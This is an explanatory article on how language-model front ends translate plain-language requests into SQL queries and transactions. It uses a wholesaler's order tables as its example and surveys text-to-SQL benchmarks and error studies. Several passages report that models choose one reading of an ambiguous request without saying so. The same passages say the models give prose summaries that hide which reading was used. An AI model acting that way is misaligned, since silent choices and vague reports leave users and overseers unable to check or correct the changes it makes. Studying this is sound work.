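# Oversight when language models turn plain-language requests into database queries and transactions

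## How does a request in plain language become an action on a database?

Most businesses keep their records in relational databases, which hold information in tables that refer to one another. Programs read and change those tables in a standard language, SQL. For decades, people who wanted something from a database learned SQL, asked a colleague who knew it, or used forms and reports that a programmer had built. Now they can also type a request in ordinary English to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce prose and code. The model turns the request into an instruction, which the database carries out. Researchers call producing SQL from such requests text-to-SQL. The language model and the software around it form the front end, the part of the system that receives the request.

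A mistranslation is an instruction that runs without error but does something other than what the person meant. In a sales report, it produces a wrong figure. If the front end can also change records, it may cancel the wrong orders. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends a good deal on how the system translates the request and how much of the translation it shows on the screen.

### A small database

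Consider a wholesaler of catering supplies with three tables. The table `orders` has one row for each order:

| order_id | customer | order_date | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Harbour Café | 2026-10-29 | open |
| 1042 | Bell & Sons | 2026-11-09 | open |
| 1043 | Northside School | 2026-11-12 | shipped |
| 1044 | Harbour Café | 2026-11-27 | open |
| 1045 | Mill Bakery | 2026-12-02 | open |

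The table `order_lines` lists what each order contains:

| order_id | product | quantity | unit_price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | coffee filters | 10 | 8.00 |
| 1042 | paper cups | 20 | 15.00 |
| 1043 | napkins | 50 | 4.00 |
| 1043 | trays | 10 | 12.00 |
| 1044 | paper cups | 6 | 15.00 |
| 1045 | napkins | 15 | 4.00 |

And `payments` records the money that has come in:

| payment_id | order_id | amount | paid_on |
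|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1042 | 300.00 | 2026-11-16 |
| 502 | 1043 | 100.00 | 2026-11-20 |

Bell & Sons have paid in full. The school has paid 100.00 of the 320.00 it owes. Nobody has paid anything towards the other three orders.

The schema describes these tables, their columns and the links between them, for instance that `order_id` in `payments` refers to an order in `orders`. This schema has no column for "paid" or "unpaid", so anyone who wants to know whether an order is paid must work it out from the payments, and perhaps from the order lines as well.

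A query reads data and changes nothing. This one lists the November orders:

```sql
SELECT order_id, customer
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01';
```

`SELECT` names the columns to show, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` sets the condition a row must meet. The query returns orders 1042, 1043 and 1044.

Changes come in transactions. Suppose Harbour Café sends 80.00 for order 1041, and a clerk has to record the payment and close the order:

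```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO payments VALUES (503, 1041, 80.00, '2026-12-04');
UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE order_id = 1041;
COMMIT;
```

A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. `COMMIT` makes the changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` discards them. PostgreSQL's *Transactions*, a page in the manual of a widely used database system, gives the example of a bank transfer, where no one wants money to reach one account without leaving the other. By default, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, each statement issued without an explicit `BEGIN` is its own transaction. The database commits it as soon as it succeeds, so no one can roll back a lone `UPDATE` after reading its result.

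### One request, step by step

On 4 December 2026, with the tables as first shown, a sales manager types "Cancel last month's unpaid orders".

The front end sends the model this sentence along with the schema and, usually, other material. Genie, a product of the data company Databricks that answers questions about a firm's data, is a well-documented case. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* lists table and column descriptions, sample values, example queries, written instructions from the firm's own experts, and the earlier conversation, minus its oldest parts if the text has grown too long. By default, the manager sees only the sentence on the screen and perhaps a sign that something is happening. From the assembled text, the model has to identify a request for a change that applies to a whole group of orders. It also has to determine whether cancelling an order in this database means setting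 its status to "cancelled" or deleting its rows.

The model next has to choose the tables and columns. Dates and statuses are in `orders`, evidence of payment is in `payments`, and the amount owed is calculated from the quantities and prices in `order_lines`. In *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, Bogliolo (2026) examines a very similar request, "Which invoices are still unpaid for customer ACME?", and identifies six jobs for a model that writes SQL, including finding out how the schema represents "unpaid" and deciding which unmentioned business filters belong in the query. As Bogliolo points out, the user didn't ask about any of these jobs, and the model does them afresh for every request, with some random variation, all of which happens out of the user's sight.

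Then the model has to fix the meaning of the words. "Unpaid" may mean that no payment has arrived, or that the customer has not paid in full. "Last month" may mean November or the thirty days up to today. Each combination picks out a different set of orders:

| | No payment at all | Not paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| November | 1044 | 1043, 1044 |
| Last thirty days | 1044, 1045 | 1043, 1044, 1045 |

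A colleague in the accounts department would probably know which one the manager had in mind, or would ask. Some front ends also ask. For example, if a question mentions customers who "churned", Genie may ask what that means, according to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*. If the model does not ask, it chooses an interpretation, and that choice is visible only in the SQL.

Suppose it settles on November and no payment at all. It writes:

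```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01'
  AND order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM payments);
```

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, express the writing step for queries as a formula:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Here *q* is the question, *S* is the schema, and the output is the query *Q* with the highest probability given both. The survey defines correctness separately, as agreement between the result and the intent of the question. The formula does not include intent. The model has only the manager's words, the schema and any notes the front end supplies, so the most probable SQL may still not match what this manager wants on this occasion.

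The front end sends the statement to the database, which changes every row that meets the condition. According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE*, the database replies with only the word `UPDATE` and a count, here `UPDATE 1`. A count of zero is not an error. The database also lists the changed rows if the statement includes a `RETURNING` clause.

Finally, the model reports back in prose, for example, "I have cancelled last month's unpaid orders (1 order)." This repeats the manager's own words and, apart from the number, would fit any of the four readings in the table. A manager who has not counted the orders beforehand has no reason to find the number odd.

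Products differ in how much they add to such a report. According to Databricks' documentation, when Genie answers a question with SQL, it shows a short summary, a table of results and the names of the source tables. The user can click "Show code" to see the SQL and expand another section to see how Genie interpreted the question. A user with some ability to read SQL can therefore check the translation. The documentation also warns that an identical prompt may produce different outputs at different times, so checking one answer does not verify later answers to the same prompt.

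### Free SQL and prepared operations

So far the model has written its own SQL. Some vendors offer exactly this. Google's Cloud SQL service has a tool for AI agents, `execute_sql`, which according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* runs any valid SQL statement, including statements that change the data or the structure of the tables. The page labels the tool as destructive. Google Cloud also provides a separate version that runs only read-only statements. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard by which models find and call outside tools.)

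In the other design a developer writes the SQL ahead of time and leaves gaps in it, and the model only picks an operation and fills the gaps. Google's *Tools*, the documentation for a different product, has the example of a flight search in which the model supplies an airline code and a flight number. For the wholesaler, a developer might prepare an operation with the name `cancel_unpaid_orders`:

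```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_date >= $1 AND order_date < $2
  AND status = 'open'
  AND order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM payments);
```

The model supplies two dates, for `$1` and `$2`. It can no longer touch a shipped order through this operation or change the meaning of "unpaid", but it can still choose the wrong dates or the wrong operation. The developer's definition of "unpaid" now applies to everybody, including a manager who would have counted the school's part-paid order. Because the developer now makes this decision instead of the model, it is stable and open to review, though the manager may see no more of it than before. Google recommends prepared operations for live applications and regards free SQL as typically safe only with a developer in the loop. The section on limits covers how much protection prepared operations give.

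Many real systems fall somewhere between the two. For example, Microsoft lets agents connect to its Dynamics 365 software for finance and supply chains. An earlier version of this connection, which Microsoft is retiring in 2026, had thirteen fixed tools for particular business functions. Its replacement has general tools that let an agent create, read, update and delete records, fill in forms and press their buttons, or call code that a developer has written. To change a record, the agent chooses the kind of record, the row and the new value, within the permissions of the user's role, but it does not write SQL.

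### Where such front ends are in use

Tools that translate plain language into queries are commonly used on data warehouses, the large databases that companies keep for analysis. Databricks says the SQL that its tool Genie generates is always read-only, so a mistranslation can mislead people but cannot alter the records. If a user asks about data they aren't allowed to see, Genie returns an empty response, which the user could easily take to mean that no such data exists.

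Order management is closer to the wholesaler's case. Oracle's *AI Agentic App* documentation describes a workspace in which customer service staff can cancel an order, or a single line of one, by typing or speaking a request. The software matches the stated reason to the nearest entry on a list and fills in a default if the employee gives none, so the record of why an order was cancelled may contain a reason that no person gave. ServiceNow's *Order capture AI agent* (2026) handles requests such as setting the quantity to 50 for every item in an order. Its tools are mostly prepared operations, with names like `bulk_apply_discount` and `undo_last_action`. An administrator can also turn on a setting, off by default, that lets AI agents from other companies use the agent, so a request may come from software rather than a person.

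Systems for customer records have similar features. Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker* describes an assistant that creates and modifies records with the permissions of the person using it, but checks those permissions only after the person confirms the action. In a related product, Salesforce supplies standard actions with preconfigured inputs and outputs, and the language model selects which records and fields to pass to them.

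### Why the database does not object

A database checks the instructions it receives. It rejects SQL that breaks the rules of the language or refers to a column that does not exist, and it refuses changes that the account has no permission to make. It also enforces constraints, which are rules about the data that someone has declared in advance. In the PostgreSQL manual's example, a product's price must be positive, and the database returns an error if someone tries to store a price that is not.

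The database cannot check the SQL against the manager's sentence, because in the usual arrangement the front end passes on only the SQL. If the model left out the two date conditions, the statement would cancel orders 1041, 1044 and 1045, and the database would treat it as equally valid to the first. In principle the wholesaler could add a rule to the database that forbids cancelling shipped orders, but no rule of that kind can express what the manager meant by "last month" on 4 December.

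Models also don't reliably follow rules that no one has told them about. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports a test of two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, on six business rules. For each rule, each model wrote the SQL for one concrete insert or update five times. When the prompt did not mention the rules, every response was a plain SQL statement that would have broken the rule without causing an error. The researchers built each scenario around a rule, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, but it does show that a schema alone may give a model no hint that a rule exists.

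A silent mistranslation runs without an error and gives a plausible result. *TAHOE* (2026) similarly distinguishes syntax errors, which the database rejects, from semantic errors, where the SQL runs but returns the wrong data. A syntax error produces a message that the front end can use to try again. Detecting a semantic error requires either a known correct answer or a person to check the result. *SafeQL* (2026) gives an example in which a value in the query differs from the stored value only in capitalization, and the query returns an empty result with no error. In the wholesaler's database, a search for orders with the status "Open" would find nothing for the same reason, and the manager might conclude that no orders were open.

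Researchers who want to count such failures therefore need the correct answers in advance. They assemble a benchmark, a set of test questions about sample databases, and for each question they record the SQL that they consider correct. This is the gold query. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's SQL returns the same result as the gold query, which Dave and colleagues write as

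$$EX = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\right)$$

*N* is the number of questions, *f* gives the result of running a query on the question's database *D*, and 𝕀 is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they do not. The SQL may look quite different from the gold query, since only the results are compared.

Suppose the question is "Which of last month's orders are unpaid?" and the gold query lists November orders with no payment, returning only order 1044. A model that counts part-paid orders as unpaid returns 1043 and 1044 and scores 0. If the school's order, 1043, is removed from the sample data, the same SQL returns only 1044 and scores 1. Dave and colleagues note that such coincidental matches are a particular risk with small databases.

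## How can a translation be wrong and still run without an error?

Once the model has the schema, most of its remaining mistakes cause no error. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, with 500 questions about TPC-H, a standard test database with customers, orders and order lines, much like the wholesaler's. Without the schema, 488 of the 500 queries failed with an error, mostly because the model had invented tables or columns. With the schema and an automatic check on the names, 187 answers were still wrong, and 174 of those came from queries that ran normally. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on BIRD, a widely used benchmark with realistic databases. The best of the four systems tested, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 497 wrong queries, and 490 of them ran.

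Self-correction helps mainly with errors that the database reports. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that self-correction by Claude Opus 4.6 fixed every execution error except timeouts and one undefined column, but did not fix the queries that ran and returned the wrong data. *NL2SQLBench* (2026), which compares several systems, reports that wrong queries that run still greatly outnumber failing ones after the systems revise their queries.

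Some researchers sort faulty queries by the part of the SQL that needs changing. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), for instance, has categories for columns, tables, values, functions and clauses. This helps the person repairing the query. For oversight, knowing why the SQL went wrong is more useful, because the cause helps identify who has the missing information, which may be the manager, the accounts department or a database specialist.

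### The request has more than one reading

Suppose the wholesaler's real tables are much larger than the sample, and `payments` has an extra column, `cleared_on`, which stays empty until the bank confirms the money. Among November's orders, 40 have no payment, 25 are part-paid, and 10 have a bank transfer for the full amount that has not cleared. "Cancel last month's unpaid orders" now has at least three readings:

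| Meaning of "unpaid" | Orders it covers | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| No payment recorded | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded payments are less than the order total | 40 + 25 | 65 |
| Cleared payments are less than the order total | 40 + 25 + 10 | 75 |

Every version runs without an error. If the manager meant the first and the model generated the third, the front end cancels 35 orders from customers who have already sent money.

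Whether a phrase is ambiguous depends on the database as well as on the English. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCS* that "New York" may be a city or a state, but has only one possible meaning in a database that records cities and not states. They sort ambiguities by what a phrase could match: several columns, several tables, several values, or several ways of computing the answer. Earlier test sets left out most ambiguities of the last kind. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) describes two of these test sets. AmbiQT contains questions in which a name fits more than one column or table. AMBROSIA includes sentences with an unclear structure, such as "orders and payments from November", where "from November" may or may not apply to the orders.

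It is easy to miss that a query has chosen one of several ways to calculate a result. If a shop rents out one film at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average number of days is $1.50. Either could answer a request for the "average rental price per day". Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) give this example in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. They wanted to find out whether models cannot compute the second answer or just don't mention it.

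One test used 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two requests specify different readings, and the third is the same except that it leaves the choice open. The prompt instructed the models to state any important assumption and to supply SQL for other readings. The test covered two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the specific requests, with 80% to 98% correct, but much worse on the open ones. Even in the sets where a model had answered both specific versions correctly, Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings only 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Across all the sets, the models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of cases. They did worst on ties. If two customers share tenth place in a top ten, a query can return ten rows or eleven, and no model gave both versions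 in more than one set.

The prompt invited alternatives, so a front end that asks for only one query would probably do no better. The test sets don't show how often people make ambiguous requests, because the researchers built every set around requests that leave a choice open. For a rough estimate, Xu and colleagues went through BIRD's development questions and found that about one in ten gives a different answer if a reader settles such a choice the other way.

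Letting the model ask questions helps only if it notices what to ask. Hu and colleagues wrote 101 ambiguous questions about six existing databases, starting from drafts by a language model, and gave 23 models a simulated user who could clarify what each question meant. GPT-6 Sol got the right result in 51.8% of tasks, and in 74.6% when it was given the intended readings at the start. Without those readings, the older GPT-5 did best, with 57.9%. At its default setting, it found every ambiguity, with all its readings, in 59% of tasks, but its lists always included extras, so a real user would have had to pick out the useful questions from some pointless ones.

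### The firm has a definition and the model uses another

Only the manager can settle an ambiguous request, but a business term already has a settled meaning, even if it is written in a finance manual the model has never received, or nowhere at all. Suppose the accounts department calls an order unpaid only when the customer's 30 days to pay have run out. On 4 December, 40 orders have no payment, but only 6 of them are past the 30 days. A model that is asked to cancel unpaid orders and doesn't know the rule cancels all 40, including 34 whose customers still had time to pay.

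*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,066 questions based on the logs of staff at one company, in areas such as finance and human resources. Answering 96% of the questions requires knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema. The best of eight systems, the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8% correctly from the question and schema alone, 15.9% with the relevant business document, and 21.4% with short expert notes on the rules that mattered. Human experts scored 33.5%, 46.2% and 84.0% under the same three conditions on a sample of 212 questions.

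The experts' first score suggests that much of the necessary information was missing. Missing definitions cannot fully explain the systems' failures, though, because the systems still failed on most questions when given the rules. Many of the questions need very long SQL, and nearly every system failed on the company's finance questions however much help it had. The results also come from only one company, so the percentages may not carry over to a firm with simpler rules.

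A query can also become wrong when a definition changes. If the wholesaler shortens its payment terms from 30 days to 14, a stored query with the old rule will still run. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) tests models on pairs of old and new definitions for the same request, and on some of its data the two definitions give identical results. For the wholesaler, this would happen on any day when no unpaid order was between 14 and 30 days old, so checking the query's results that day would not reveal the error.

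### The wrong table or column

Suppose the model gets the meaning right but ends its cancellation statement with the wrong column:

```sql
  AND order_id NOT IN (SELECT payment_id FROM payments);
```

Both columns exist and hold whole numbers, so the database runs the statement. In the sample tables, the payments are numbered 501 and 502, and the orders start at 1041. No order number matches a payment number, so every November order looks unpaid. The statement cancels orders 1042, 1043 and 1044, although Bell & Sons had paid for 1042 in full.

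Someone would probably notice a result this bad, but others are less obvious. Gong and colleagues use a BIRD question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The correct answer is 26. The model's query matched client numbers to account numbers, which are unrelated. It also contained two misspelled values, so it returned 0. Correcting only the spelling gives 23, which a person expecting a couple of dozen clients would have no reason to doubt.

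A translation has more chances to go wrong in a database that has grown over many years. In another example from Gong and colleagues, such a database may contain both a `dept` table and a `department` table. Even in a tidy database, several columns may fit one word in the request. For a BIRD question about schools in Riverside, Xu and colleagues got six rows when they searched the district column, seven with the city column and sixty with the county column.

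A query can run even when it names a column that isn't in the table it refers to. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a query whose subquery, a query nested inside it, referred to a column `disp_id` that the clients table didn't have. The database matched the name to a table in the outer query instead, which made the condition true for every row.

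### Faulty logic

Sometimes the model has the right meaning, tables and columns, and the SQL still computes something else. Joins are a common place for this. Suppose `orders` also stores each order's total, and the wholesaler has one order for 100 with two lines and one for 50 with a single line. Asked what the orders are worth, the model brings in the order lines, perhaps because they hold the prices:

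```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o
JOIN order_lines l ON l.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The join produces one row for every order line and repeats the order's total in each row, so the database adds 100 + 100 + 50 and returns 250 instead of 150.

The same repetition can make counts too high. A BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular partner bank. Counting the joined rows gives 2,260, the answer BIRD records, while counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues consider the question ambiguous because it has no word such as "distinct", but it is hard to read "how many accounts" as meaning the number of joined rows.

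Missing values can also make a query leave out rows the user wanted. SQL represents a missing value as `NULL`, and an ordinary comparison with `NULL` gives "unknown". `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. Suppose there are 100 orders, of which 8 are cancelled and 5 have no status because someone imported them from an old system. A search for orders that are not cancelled, with the condition `status <> 'cancelled'`, returns 87 orders instead of the 92 the manager would expect, because it leaves out the 5 with no status.

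The manager's cancellation statement has a similar weakness even when it uses the right column. It looks for orders whose number is `NOT IN` the list of order numbers in `payments`. If the accounts department has entered even one payment without an order number, because a customer forgot to give one, that list contains a `NULL`. The database then can't confirm that any order is absent from the list, so it cancels nothing and returns `UPDATE 0`. The manager may conclude that everybody has paid.

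The third fault concerns the end of the month. Suppose `order_date` stores the time of day as well as the date, and the model writes

```sql
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'
```

The database treats the second date as midnight at the start of 30 November, so the range excludes any order placed later that day, such as one at 09:15. The condition `order_date < '2026-12-01'` includes the whole day.

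Shen and colleagues collected other examples. In one, a query for the fastest driver compared speeds stored as text. It ranked 91.610 above 257.320 because 9 comes after 2. In another, the database divided two whole numbers and returned 1 when the correct answer was 1.416.

### The wrong set of records

A query can perform the right operation on the wrong records. Suppose the wholesaler opens a second depot and keeps both depots' orders in one table. The manager of the first depot asks the model to cancel the orders with no payment, meaning only the 28 that belong to that depot. People at a depot don't name it every time they mention their orders, and the manager would be surprised to hear that the request could be read another way. The model cancels all 40 orders with no payment, including 12 that are a colleague's responsibility.

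Liao and colleagues call this kind of failure "wrong scope", where the model picks the wrong reporting period, organisational unit or level of detail. The scope can also change between parts of a query. In a case from Shen and colleagues, a subquery looked up the highest average reading score in a full table of test results, and the main query searched for that score in a smaller group of records. If the record with the top score is outside that group, the query returns nothing.

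### Which mistakes are most common?

Researchers have counted these errors, but they used different questions, models and categories. The studies by Mishra and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use models that are now old. Spider, the benchmark in the last row, is older than BIRD, and its questions are mostly easier.

| Study | Wrong answers examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 982 from Qwen 3.6 Max, on one company's questions | Wrong filter 54.6%, wrong scope 14.4%, wrong grouping or totals 10.0% |
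| Mishra and colleagues | 174 silent failures from GPT-4o-mini, on TPC-H | Wrong grouping or totals 60–70%, wrong joins 15–20%, missing or reversed filters 15–20% (all estimates) |
| Shen and colleagues | 4,602 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on BIRD and Spider | 27 types of error; more than a third of the wrong queries needed a complete rewrite and fitted none of them |

The first two studies rank the types of error in nearly opposite order, probably largely because their questions differ. The company's questions depend on private rules about which records count, while TPC-H's mostly ask for totals over orders and their line items. *UniQL* (2026), which compares versions of SQL across database systems, found that wrong values, filters, tables, columns and joins make up most failures in most versions. In one system, Drill, faulty logic was the largest group.

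The labels for the causes of failure are uncertain. Xu and colleagues gave two models the same set of failures and the same evidence, and the models agreed on the cause of only 53% of the failures. *PV-SQL* (2026) also used a model to sort failures on BIRD, and attributed 33.9% to assembling the query rather than misunderstanding the question or the database. A manual check of 100 labels found 88 correct. All of these studies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the benchmark's recorded answer, which is sometimes itself wrong.

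Better models seem to make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes are silent. Shen and colleagues ran one system, MAC-SQL, on BIRD with two models. With GPT-3.5 they found 786 errors, including 96 of the kinds that normally stop a query from running. With GPT-4o they found 448 errors, including only 17 of those kinds. A few silent errors became more frequent, such as comparing a value with only the first item of a list.

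More recent evidence also suggests that writing SQL is no longer the main difficulty. Xu and colleagues gave four models 100 BIRD questions as worded, and the models answered between 49% and 74% correctly. When they replaced each question with an exact English description of the recorded SQL, the scores rose to between 96% and 100%. These descriptions include even arbitrary details, such as which columns to show, so the gap overstates the effect of unclear wording. But managers would not write such descriptions, and anyone who could would have little need for the front end.

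### The same mistake in a query and in a transaction

If the join that turned 150 into 250 is in a query, the manager sees the figure at once and can run another query if it looks too high. If nobody notices the error, the figure goes into a report and the mistake may never be found. Choices of calculation have also misled people for years where no language model was involved. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country before combining the results, so a single year of high debt in one country counted as much as a long run of such years in another. When other researchers corrected the data and gave every year equal weight, they found that high-debt countries grew by 2.2% a year, whereas the study had reported that they shrank by 0.1%.

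If a transaction uses the same join to refund the two orders and creates one refund per row, the first customer receives 200 instead of 100. The manager sees a message that the refunds have gone out. The customer is the only person likely to notice the extra money soon, and has little reason to mention it.

Wrongly cancelled orders do lead to complaints, but the complaints come late. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for plain-language commands that act on a computer's files. For example, "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" doesn't specify whether to include files in subfolders. They argue that people who give commands this way are further from the exact logic, so they have more trouble predicting what could go wrong and may notice a mistake only after many other operations. By then, undoing it may conflict with later changes, and the effects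 of calls to outside systems cannot easily be undone.

By the time the first customer rings about one of the 35 orders that the manager never meant to cancel, the warehouse may have sold the goods to somebody else, and the cancellation emails have gone out. Staff can set the orders back to "open", but first they have to find them. That is difficult unless the database keeps a history of changes, because the `status` column shows the same value for orders that someone cancelled for good reason. A transaction that does too little is even harder to notice. If the date condition misses 30 November, that day's unpaid orders stay open and tie up stock, but no customer has a reason to complain.

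### When the request itself is mistaken

A correct translation can also do damage. Suppose the manager uses "unpaid" to mean that no payment is recorded, the model translates it that way, and the front end cancels the 40 orders that match. One of them is for a hospital that pays quarterly by agreement, which the manager had forgotten. The SQL did what the manager meant, and a colleague writing it by hand would have cancelled the same order. Comparing the SQL with the request could not have caught the mistake, but a list of the affected customers might have reminded the manager about the hospital.

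Typing slips are closer to the boundary between a mistaken request and a mistranslation. A manager who types "last month" on 4 December while thinking of October has made a mistaken request, because nobody could get October from those words. Both kinds of error look alike in an incident log, because in each case the front end cancelled orders that it should have left alone. To find out how many were mistranslations, the wholesaler would have to ask people what they had meant, preferably while they still remembered.

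## How accurate are language models at queries and transactions on current tests?

Test designers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what each request means. The leading systems now answer about 82% and 90% of the questions correctly on two of the best-known query tests. Neither test involves changing records, and systems that score well on public databases have often done far worse on a company's own databases. Tests in which a model cancels orders or edits accounts are newer and work differently.

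### Tests that only read data

Early researchers often tested their systems on a single database, such as one about flights, so a system could do well by learning that one schema. Spider, a 2018 benchmark, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. As Dave and colleagues explain, it tests systems on schemas they have not seen before, and its questions require joins, grouping and nested queries.

BIRD followed in 2023 with larger and messier data. According to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, it has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, and many of the stored values keep their original untidy formats. Questions can come with a hint about the subject. One hint is that only an account's owner can take out a loan, from which the model can infer the condition `account.type = 'OWNER'`. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, which researchers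 still use as the human baseline.

BIRD's scoring treats each result as an unordered set of rows, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes, so row order and repeated rows don't affect the score. If the wholesaler's manager asked for last month's orders with the largest first, a model that returned the right orders unsorted would still pass.

Spider 2.0, from 2024, has 632 tasks based on how companies use their data. The databases often have more than 1,000 columns and sit in cloud services with their own versions of SQL. A task may take several queries, some of them over 100 lines long, and the model can explore the database and correct its own work. In the original study, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. A later version of the study gives 21.3% for Spider 2.0.

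BEAVER tests models on real private data warehouses with hundreds of tables. Its questions were reconstructed from logs of queries that people had run, so someone once needed each answer. It also scores the steps separately (finding the tables, matching phrases to columns, writing the SQL), which helps show where a wrong answer began. Dave and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models do much worse on BEAVER than on public tests.

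### The best scores so far

Scores on BIRD's test questions have roughly doubled since 2023:

| System | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | March 2023 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 | July 2023 | 54.9% |
| Distillery with GPT-4o | July 2024 | 71.8% |
| Google Cloud's single model | November 2025 | 76.1% |
| Google's Gemini-SQL2 | mid-2026 | 80.0% |
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | best published result in late 2026 | 81.7% |
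| Data engineers and database students | – | 93.0% |

The figure for Gemini-SQL2 comes from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, which also gives about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google claimed first place even though its score was below Agentar-Scale-SQL's, probably because BIRD ranks single models separately. According to Google Cloud, that ranking restricts the extra software entrants can put around a model, such as tools that look up examples or break the task into steps.

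Specialised training has since closed the gap with people, at least on one version of the test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*Putting Task Expertise into RL*, 2026) trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on 2,500 questions that experts had checked and corrected. The trained model wrote 16 queries for each question and returned one from the largest group with matching results. It scored 93.0% and cost 56 cents a question, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s.

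Those scores are for 498 BIRD questions whose gold queries experts had corrected. The human score comes from BIRD's original test questions, so the comparison with people is approximate. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), the technical report on the same work, also includes a manual review of the remaining failures. In 69% of them, the model's query fit a valid reading of an ambiguous question, but not the reading used in the gold query. Most of the genuine mistakes were missing filters, such as one to exclude empty values.

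An overall score can also hide large differences between easy and hard questions. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that a small model scored 68% on BIRD's 1,789 hidden test questions, with 77% on the simple ones, 65% on the moderate ones and 44% on the challenging ones. A firm whose staff mostly ask for one customer's orders might get better results than the overall score suggests, and one that needs quarterly margins by region might get much worse results.

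Scores have risen more steeply on Spider 2.0. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard covers 547 of the tasks, rewritten for the Snowflake cloud service. By the end of May 2026, the top three entries were Native mini with 90.3%, a system from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.3%, and ByteDance's ByteBrain-Agent with 84.1%.

Much of this seems to come from the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.8% with the benchmark's own basic agent and 61.4% with one built by the Chinese company Meituan. Software that helps on one test may not help on another. DIN-SQL, a method that splits a question into smaller steps, reached 85.3% on Spider with GPT-4 but 0% on the Snowflake tasks with GPT-4o. Zhu and Choi ran five systems that rank high on BIRD. The systems scored between 71% and 83% on the corrected BIRD questions, but between 10% and 35% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. The wholesaler could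 learn little from the model's name or a BIRD score about how a product will do on its own tables.

### Tests with changes and conversations

The BIRD Team's *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) has 600 tasks in which a model may have to create, change or delete records as well as read them. A second language model plays the user. Each task starts with an ambiguous request that the model has to resolve, perhaps by asking the user, followed by a second, related request. The conversation follows a fixed course in one version of the test, while in the other the model decides what to do next.

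*BIRD-INTERACT* reports that at launch GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in the fixed version and 17.00% in the free one. A model has to get both parts of a task right to complete it, which partly explains why these figures are so far below BIRD's. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to newer models.

The tau-bench family of tests, which the software company Sierra started in 2024, is closer to order management. The model plays a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and a set of prepared operations for looking up and changing records. Another model plays the customer. A later version added a telephone company, where the customer also has to take steps such as changing a phone setting. When the first version came out, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. That result is now out of date, as by August 2025 OpenAI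 was reporting 96.7% for GPT-5 on the telephone tasks.

CRMArena-Pro, which Salesforce researchers published in 2025, tests models on sales and customer service tasks using a simulated company's records. The leading models of the time completed about 58% of the tasks when the whole request came in one message, and about 35% when they had to get the details from a simulated user over several messages. The test is less informative about transactions, because the model mostly queries the records and is graded on its final answer.

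### How a test checks a change

A query returns a result that a program can compare with the gold query's result. A transaction may return only a count of rows, so tau-bench compares the state of the whole database. For the wholesaler, such a test would start with two identical copies of the three tables. The test's author decides that "last month's unpaid orders" means November orders with no payment, and makes the correct change in one copy by setting order 1044 to "cancelled". The model talks to the simulated manager and makes its own changes in the other copy. The model passes if the two copies match at the end, and fails if it has also cancelled the school's part-paid order or has left order 1044 open.

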